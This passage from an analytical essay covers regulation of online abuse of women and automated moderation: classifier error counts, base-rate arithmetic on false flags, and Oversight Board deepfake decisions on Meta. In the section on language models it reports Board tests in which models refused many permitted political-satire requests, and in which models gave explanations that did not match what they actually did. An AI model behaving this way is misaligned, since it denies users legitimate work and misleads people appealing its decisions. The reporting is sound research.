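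Khoo's proposed regulator would take a woman's complaint immediately and could order the platform to act. It would judge the case by a statutory definition of gender-based violence and by Canadian equality law, and she would not have to prove that the company's whole system was defective. In Australia, eSafety could penalise the company for a systemic failure, and she could sue or go to the complaints body if the platform's conduct breached a duty framed around safety. In the EU, regulators could fine a very large platform that failed to deal with the risk. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act also lets users seek compensation under EU and national law for loss caused by a breach.

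Human rights could inform any of these arrangements, so choosing binding law doesn't mean giving up the article's standard. ARTICLE 19 would ask whether the former partner, or someone the platform mistook for him, could challenge the restriction. Griffin's objection would remain even if Isabella won, because a remedy for one woman, or even a better blocking tool for every user, would not change a business model that rewards abuse elsewhere on the platform.

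## Whether automated systems can carry the duty

A large platform receives far more posts than its staff could read, so software will do much of the work of preventing abuse, whether the duty to prevent it comes from the UN principles or a statute. How well the software does this depends partly on its accuracy, but at least as much on how rare abuse is among the posts it checks and on what the platform does with the posts flagged.

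### A misogyny classifier from 2020

Suzor helped build software that picks out tweets abusing women, described in *Misogynistic Tweet Detection* (Bashar, Nayak and colleagues, 2020). Bashar and Nayak were computer scientists at QUT, and Suzor and the fourth author, Bridget Weir, worked in its law school. They wanted the software mainly for research, because it was almost impossible to tell whether anything platforms did about abuse was working. Current language models read text far better than this software did, but the paper gives full counts of the software's errors, which show what a single accuracy figure leaves out.

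The system first uses a keyword filter to select tweets containing "whore", "slut" or "rape", three words that an earlier study had found in a substantial portion of misogynistic tweets. The filter would also select tweets that aren't abusive, such as a news report about a rape trial, so a neural network then estimates the probability that each selected tweet is abusive.

The network represents each word as a vector, a list of 200 numbers. The numbers come from training a model to predict each word from its neighbours, so words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors. The network then slides 1,024 filters along the tweet. Each filter covers three, four or five words at a time and responds to a particular kind of phrase, so the network can learn from combinations of harmless words. Bashar and colleagues give the example of "if you know what I mean", which contains no offensive words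 but often signals a misogynistic tweet.

To train the network, the researchers labelled 5,000 tweets by hand, asking among other things whether a tweet targeted a specific person or threatened violence. They judged 1,800 to be misogynistic, and kept these and a random 1,800 of the other 3,200 so that the network wouldn't be biased towards the more common label. They used 80% of the tweets they kept for training and 20% for testing.

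Their main finding was that the network classified tweets more accurately with word vectors trained on 0.2 billion tweets containing the three keywords than with vectors trained on three billion words of Google News. Accuracy on the test tweets rose from 68.0% with the news vectors to 76.2% with the tweet vectors, a gain of 8.2 percentage points, or about 12% in relative terms. Most of the gain came from catching more abuse. The network missed 94 of the 361 misogynistic test tweets instead of 144, while the number it wrongly flagged among the 361 other tweets fell only from 87 to 78.

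The best version still missed 26% of the misogynistic tweets and wrongly flagged 22% of the others. Another version, which added words of similar meaning to each tweet, missed only 60 misogynistic tweets but wrongly flagged 137 others. Its overall accuracy was lower, but a platform most concerned about missed abuse might reasonably prefer it. A platform can't make that choice from accuracy scores alone, because it depends on how the platform weighs a woman's safety against other people's speech.

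Bashar and colleagues list several limits. They labelled only English tweets and read them literally, with little context, so they probably labelled some jokes and sarcasm as abuse. The filter drops any tweet without a keyword, so it misses "get back in the kitchen" and organised harassment in politer language. It would also miss much of the partner abuse described in the Australian interviews, such as surveillance through a shared account.

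### Why most flags can be wrong

Half of the test tweets were misogynistic, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. In *Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections*, Koch, Ghawi and colleagues (2024) collected over 10 million tweets mentioning 445 women who stood for office. They trained a Portuguese classifier on 6,000 of those tweets, chosen at random and labelled by hand. It flagged 263,900 tweets, or 2.7%. Because this count comes from a classifier, the true rate may be higher or lower, but the figure is adequate for an example.

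Suppose that 2.7% of tweets are abusive, and that a classifier catches 90% of the abusive tweets and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Both error rates are assumptions, and both are better than the 2020 network achieved. Of 100,000 tweets, 2,700 would be abusive, and the classifier would flag 2,430 of them. It would also flag 9,730 of the 97,300 non-abusive tweets, so only 20% of its 12,160 flags would be correct.

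Catching more abuse would hardly help. Even a classifier that missed nothing would be right only 22% of the time if it still flagged a tenth of harmless tweets. Reducing the wrong flags makes a much bigger difference, as the same example shows with the catch rate held at 90%:

| Harmless tweets wrongly flagged (assumed) | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
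| 10% | 2,430 | 9,730 | 20% |
| 1% | 2,430 | 973 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 2,430 | 97 | 96% |

A platform that deleted every flagged tweet in the first row would remove four harmless tweets for each abusive one. The same classifier could still help select tweets for moderators to review. They would have 12,160 tweets to check instead of 100,000, and would still see 90% of the abuse. Its flags would also be more reliable on posts that users had already reported. If half of those posts were abusive, 90% of its flags would be right.

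Some misogynistic tweets are also not ones a platform should remove. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, a user asks a candidate whether she has put on weight again and tells her to update her photo. The tweet is demeaning, but a platform that deleted every such remark about politicians would remove a great deal of lawful speech.

The Brazilian classifier was more valuable for research than for listing posts to delete. Koch and colleagues found that 94% of candidates tended to tweet less in the week after misogynistic tweets increased. They examined only the weeks that departed from a candidate's usual activity, about a fifth of the total, and other campaign events could have affected both the number of misogynistic tweets and how much candidates tweeted. The study therefore doesn't prove that abuse silenced anyone. Its findings are consistent with LEAF's account of women going online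 less, and they are based on what candidates did rather than what they remembered.

### Language models as moderators

Meta announced plans in March 2026 to use advanced AI models for content moderation. These are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), they could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in languages with little training data and spare human reviewers some distressing material. The Board also lists known weaknesses, including bias, invented facts and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In October it asked the public for evidence on how such models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers. The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's system, but its announcement gives no error rates.

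Three months earlier, the Oversight Board had published its own tests of language models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which credits the leadership of Suzor, a Board member, and two of its staff, Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver. The tests covered what models will write, not what they would remove, and weren't about abuse of women. The Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five places that punish political criticism, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five that mostly don't. The requests came from Australia, so Thai or Saudi law gave the models no obvious reason to refuse.

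The Board could not establish why this happened, but the result matters for moderation because a model may treat similar cases differently even if nobody wrote a rule requiring it. A company using such a model to find gender-based violence would need to compare its errors across languages and groups of women before launch. An impact assessment should include this kind of comparison.

The Board expects language models to give users better reasons for moderation decisions, but it warns in its July report that the reasons models give do not reliably explain their behaviour. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised named leaders of other countries. If a model rejected a woman's report, she might use her appeal to answer a fluent explanation that had nothing to do with the actual cause of the rejection.

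In the July report, the Board also tested the classifiers it used to count refusals, which were built on a small language model. They agreed with human labels on 97% of 390 responses. However, most refusals are easy to recognise, and the human reviewers agreed almost perfectly with one another. In the Brazilian study, the two people labelling misogyny had an agreement score of 0.785, where 1 would be perfect. If people disagree about what counts as misogyny, software can't match all of them. And if only 2.7% of tweets were abusive, even a model that correctly classified 97% of both abusive and harmless tweets would flag more harmless tweets than abusive ones.

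### Lost evidence from Syria

In 2017, YouTube deleted footage of the Syrian war, including videos of possible war crimes, after it began using software to find extremist material. A video of an atrocity can look much the same whether the person posting it wants to celebrate the attack or have someone prosecuted for it. The person who filmed it may have no other copy.

In a 2019 paper with Witness and Syrian Archive, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined how rules against extremist content affect this kind of documentation. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) also quotes a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing. Wrongful removal is therefore hard to measure as well as harmful, because a prosecutor doesn't know about a video that vanished before anyone saw it,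 whereas a woman who receives a threat knows that the platform failed to stop it.

The second part of the series cites documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta. EFF writes that the company's terrorism detection "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic content from the platform. On that reading, the figure is close to the example above, in which 80% of flags were wrong.

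Software that looks for abuse of women could make the same mistake as YouTube's. A woman who publishes screenshots of threats she has received is repeating the sender's words, and a classifier that ignores context may flag her post. Losing evidence, like exposing an intimate image, is an irreversible harm. Hiding a post and keeping a copy until someone has reviewed it, as in the intimate-image example, would often guard against both harms.

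### Three deepfakes that Meta left up

The Oversight Board's 2026 decisions on deepfakes concern the opposite error. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, decided in June, the post was an eight-second Instagram video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's automated system flagged it the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but did not prioritize it for human review. Two users then reported it and one of them appealed, but nobody reviewed the reports or the appeal.

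That user told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. After the Board raised the case, Meta's experts reviewed the video and left it up but restricted it to adults. Meta's rule on intimate images required a sign that the person shown had not consented. The company said it had no indication that she was "a real person", because she had not reported the video herself. To report it, she would have needed to watch for abuse on a service she had left.

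The Board ordered Meta to remove the video, and held that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default. It recommended that Meta:

- treat signs of sexualised AI impersonation as evidence that the person did not consent;
- let users choose "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, that can report such images for them;
- give this kind of abuse its own category in reporting and appeal forms worldwide.

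Meta reasonably objected to reports from third parties because it can't easily check whether they speak for the person shown, and false reports could remove images shared by consenting adults. Connected accounts would meet that objection, because the user would name her representatives in advance. They would not help someone who had never had an account, or who had closed hers before choosing anyone. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to consider reports from any account holder who recognised a person without an account.

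The Board also considered letting users opt in to a system that would search uploads for their faces. The system might have protected some women, but the platform would have had to scan many other people's faces. The Board rejected the idea because facial recognition raises serious concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias.

In September the Board decided two more cases. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* concerns a Facebook video that made a Labour councillor in Scotland appear to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She and another user reported it and both appealed, but no human reviewed it until the Board asked about it. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), Meta writes that it left the video up because the words concerned some refugees rather than refugees in general, the video seemed intended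 as comedy, and the rule against unwanted manipulated images did not protect adult public figures.

A majority of the Board disagreed about the refugees and ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. A minority thought it was political speech aimed at the councillor's supposed views. Because she was a public figure, the Board did not find that Meta had to remove it as bullying. The councillor got the removal she wanted only because the video also attacked refugees. A fake that damaged her just as badly without mentioning them might have stayed up, perhaps with a label.

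The other September case involved a young Muslim woman who had given a news interview as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. The Oversight Board's *Board to Analyze AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* says that widespread abuse about her appearance followed. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), someone altered the footage so that she appeared to claim an official health role, exercise in a gym and eat junk food while giving advice about eating. Meta left the video up because it did not state that her appearance was inferior, and because Meta's rule on manipulated images did not cover false depictions of someone's conduct. The insult is much easier to see if the viewer knows about the earlier abuse. A language model could take that abuse into account, but only if the platform supplied the information.

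The Board overturned Meta's decision in this case too. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports nine recommendations across the two September cases and a 60-day deadline for Meta to respond. In the councillor's case, the Board called for wider use of "high risk" labels, heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive deepfakes, and data on how often Meta applies its labels. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reports that the Board also wants Meta to prioritize AI-generated content when users report it.

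According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, Meta had to respond to the June recommendations but did not have to adopt them. The Board says that Meta has not meaningfully implemented several proposals about sexualised deepfakes that it made almost two years earlier, although Meta did extend its rule on intimate images to AI-generated ones in 2025.

The Board chose these three cases for their importance, so they can't show how often Meta's systems miss abuse, but they do show that detection was not always the problem. Software found the Instagram video within a day, and users reported both that video and the councillor's. Meta then concluded in all three cases that the post broke none of its rules. More accurate software would also have left the videos up if it had applied the rules as Meta understood them. Faster human review would not have been enough either,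 because Meta's experts made the same decision in June.

Meta therefore can't meet its responsibility by improving its classifiers alone. People have to decide what counts as consent, whose report is good enough and whether a councillor deserves less protection than her neighbour. Software can then apply those decisions to far more posts than people could review. After the September ruling on the campaigner, Meta said it would remove the video within seven days and, where technically possible, act on identical content "in the same context". Software is well suited to finding copies because someone has already judged the original. The condition about context matters because a news report exposing the fake might show the same footage.
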